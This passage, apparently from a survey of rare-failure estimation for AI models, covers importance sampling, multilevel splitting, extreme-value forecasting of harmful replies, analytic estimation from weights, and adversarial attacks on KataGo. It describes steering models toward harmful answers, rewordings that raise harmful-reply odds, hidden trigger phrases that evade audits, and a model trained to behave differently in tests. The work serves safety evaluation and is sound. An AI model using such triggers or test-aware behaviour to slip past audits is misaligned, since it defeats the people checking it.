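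Importance sampling can miss failures that differ from the ones it makes more likely. If the model above also failed on five copies of "blue", the true probability of failure would double. But the new distribution makes "blue" rarer, so the auditor would almost certainly never see that failure and would still report 10^−10.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity, without having to find a failing input. On each run, the better one records the list of numbers from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

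Suppose the target token wins only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large in one run in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, about seven have a large first part and about seven have a large second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Both parts are large in about 43 of them, which gives an estimate of 10^−8. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but it can be badly wrong if they are only uncorrelated, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

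Importance sampling was more accurate overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

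### A new estimator and a new way of scoring

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, changed both the method of estimation and the way of judging it. Their estimator uses multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It works on internal activity in four steps:

1. Draw a population of possible internal states from a distribution fitted to ordinary runs.
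2. Score each state by how far the target token is behind the leading token.
3. Discard the states below a threshold and copy the others. Then move the copies at random, rejecting moves that fall below the threshold and favouring states that are likely under the fitted distribution.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.

The estimate is the product of the shares of the population that pass each threshold. For example, if a tenth passes each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 10^−8.

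Wu and Hilton had judged an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss Wu and Hilton use is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite at zero, and the user can set how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates.

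The best method depends on how much weight underestimates get relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias.

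These results come from the same very small models and single-token outputs that Wu and Hilton used. Splitting can also reach internal states that no text would produce, and the fitted distribution may be wrong in the extreme region that matters. The "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain at the low end, because an event with a probability of 10^−9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

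### Harmful replies and very long ones

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete replies. They estimate how likely a model is to answer a fixed prompt harmfully, given that it picks its words partly at random. They first sent five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

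| Model | One reply, always using the most probable token | At least one of 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through such errors alone.

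To avoid generating so many replies, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity to push it towards harmful answers. They sampled replies from a blend of the two versions and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the blend. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

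They then had another model reword each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be of very little use in predicting the probability for a paraphrase.

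This method requires access to the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) uses splitting with only black-box access to estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long reply, which wastes computing power. Its method turns random numbers into 40-token prompts with the help of a small open model. It keeps the 10% of prompts that get the longest replies, makes small random changes to them, and repeats the process.

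For GPT-5.4, a tenth of the prompts led to at least 3,706 tokens of output. Among prompts that passed this threshold, 13% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is 0.1 × 0.13, or 1.3%. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 required three intermediate thresholds and was about one in 3,000 after 3,700 queries.

These prompts are strings of mostly unrelated words, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates in normal use. A failure rate always depends on the distribution of prompts as well as the model, and the choice of prompts has a large effect here. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 55% when the model's own vocabulary shaped the prompts and 0.9% when another model's did.

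Splitting also needs a measure that rises before the failure occurs. Reply length works well because prompts with fairly long replies can lead to prompts with very long ones. If a model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, there may be no such measure, and splitting then does no better than random testing.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers also want to know how a model will behave when it answers many more queries than they tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. Most tests would miss the behaviour on a query where this probability is one in 10,000, but that probability still helps to estimate risk. The researchers measure these probabilities on a small set of queries and use them to forecast the highest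 probability in a much larger set.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

s = −log(−log p)

and assume that the scores have the shape known as a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s then falls in a straight line as s rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they read off the point where the share is 1/n.

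The forecast is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. For example, if the highest probability is about 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and would shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
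|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −6 | −4 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |
| Basis | test | test | forecast | forecast | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they took samples of at most 1,000 queries and forecast results for 10,000 to 500,000 queries. To save computing time, most tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword instead of any useful answer. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones.

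| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

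The researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling real replies and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The third quantity in the table can be large even when no single query is likely to get a harmful reply. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

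The forecast fails when a behaviour is isolated from the observed tail. Suppose that the queries follow the pattern above, except that one in 50,000 contains a trigger phrase that produces the behaviour 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including no such query. In that case, the ten highest scores would be the same as without the trigger, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be one in 60. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contains the phrase, which would make the true maximum 90%.

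Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Angell and colleagues report reliable forecasts with a similar method, but their test was easier in both respects. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random and used 30% to predict the worst case in the remaining 70%. Most of the queries in the 70% were therefore rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

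### Calculating from the weights

All of these methods run the model on inputs or work from samples of its internal activity. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) showed that calculating from the weights alone can sometimes do better. They studied plain layered networks with random weights, mostly ReLU networks, and estimated a particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

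Calculating an average exactly can take less work than estimating it by sampling. For example, suppose a single unit outputs max(0, z), where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take around 340,000 values of z.

In a wide network, each unit adds up the outputs of many others, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. The method calculates the mean and spread of the totals in one layer, uses formulas to work out how the ReLUs change them, and passes the results to the next layer. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distributions depart from a bell curve. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the average squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

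Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLUs gave consistent results. For networks 256 units wide, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software is slower than these counts imply.

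The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers changed the last step to output the probability that the total exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Drawing that many samples would usually give an estimate of zero.

Training could use such estimates. If a disastrous event never occurs in the training samples, ordinary training can't teach a network to avoid it. A calculated estimate of the event's probability would give training something to reduce.

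These networks differ greatly from the ones in real use. The guarantee depends on random weights, and training gives weights structure. In one experiment, the researchers used their method to train a small network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as the network learned.

The hidden trigger in the earlier example is a unit that turns on for one input in a million and adds 10 to the score of a dangerous action. It raises the score's average by 0.00001 and its variance by about 0.0001. A bell curve with the resulting average and variance would show almost no sign that the score can jump by 10.

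Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a structured part and a random part, and they expect identifying the structure to require a record of training. They also need an input distribution they can write as a formula, which nobody has for human conversation.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

An auditor who only wants to know whether a failure exists can search for one directly. Some of the clearest evidence of what such a search can find comes from the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

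In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but not see the weights. They began with older versions of KataGo that used little search, then moved on to stronger ones.

The first opponent exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result.

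A second opponent, trained against the protected version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The opponent won 95.7% of games against the protected version at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of games against KataGo without the passing rule at 10 million visits per move.

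The opponent is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In June 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues reported in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* how later networks performed against newly trained opponents.

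| KataGo network | Opponent's strategy | KataGo's visits | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before defensive training | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 network had learned to beat the original opponent. The new opponent that won 91% of games used a different strategy, and finding it took 6% of the computation used to train that network. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The strategy works less well when KataGo searches more. However, the researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits, so it is already superhuman at 512.

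Tseng and colleagues also alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made attacks harder. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

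Changing the type of network did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. A ring-building opponent beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to defend against such a ring.

These experiments date from 2022 to 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still cites the original attack, and no one appears to have published a test of newer KataGo networks against freshly trained opponents. The thesis describes an alternative search method, MADRID, which looks for varied game situations in which an agent plays badly, without having to train an opponent.

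### Counting failures

The ring weakness in KataGo arose from ordinary training, whereas Cross and colleagues constructed their spiked rewards to prove a theorem and Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests. The weakness remained in a program that was far better than any human on average, and the strategy that exploits it also worked against several other Go programs. People can reproduce it, and it comes in many sizes and shapes, so it isn't confined to a single freak position.

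A win rate of 91% means that one opponent, which steered every game towards one kind of position, usually won. It does not measure the share of positions that KataGo misjudges, which could be tiny. An opponent with normal aims might almost never create a dangerous ring.

An attacker's win rate does not show how many kinds of failure a program has. A program with one weakness and a program with a thousand could both lose 91% of games to the first successful attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a trained opponent as giving a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain.

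A failed search is also inconclusive, because it may have missed behaviour that exists. In three of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues' attackers did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. The final attacker later beat all of those defenders, so the researchers think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

If many independent searches kept finding the same few weaknesses, that would suggest there were few others that those searches could find. Most of the successful attackers in these studies used some form of ring, but many of them began as copies of the original ring-building opponent, so their agreement is weak evidence that few others remain to be found this way.

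Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling can turn any method of finding failures into a method of estimating their frequency. The auditor must be able to calculate how likely each failing input is in ordinary use and how likely the search was to produce it. For KataGo, the first calculation would require a description of how its usual opponents play, which would not fit an opponent that has studied the program's weaknesses.
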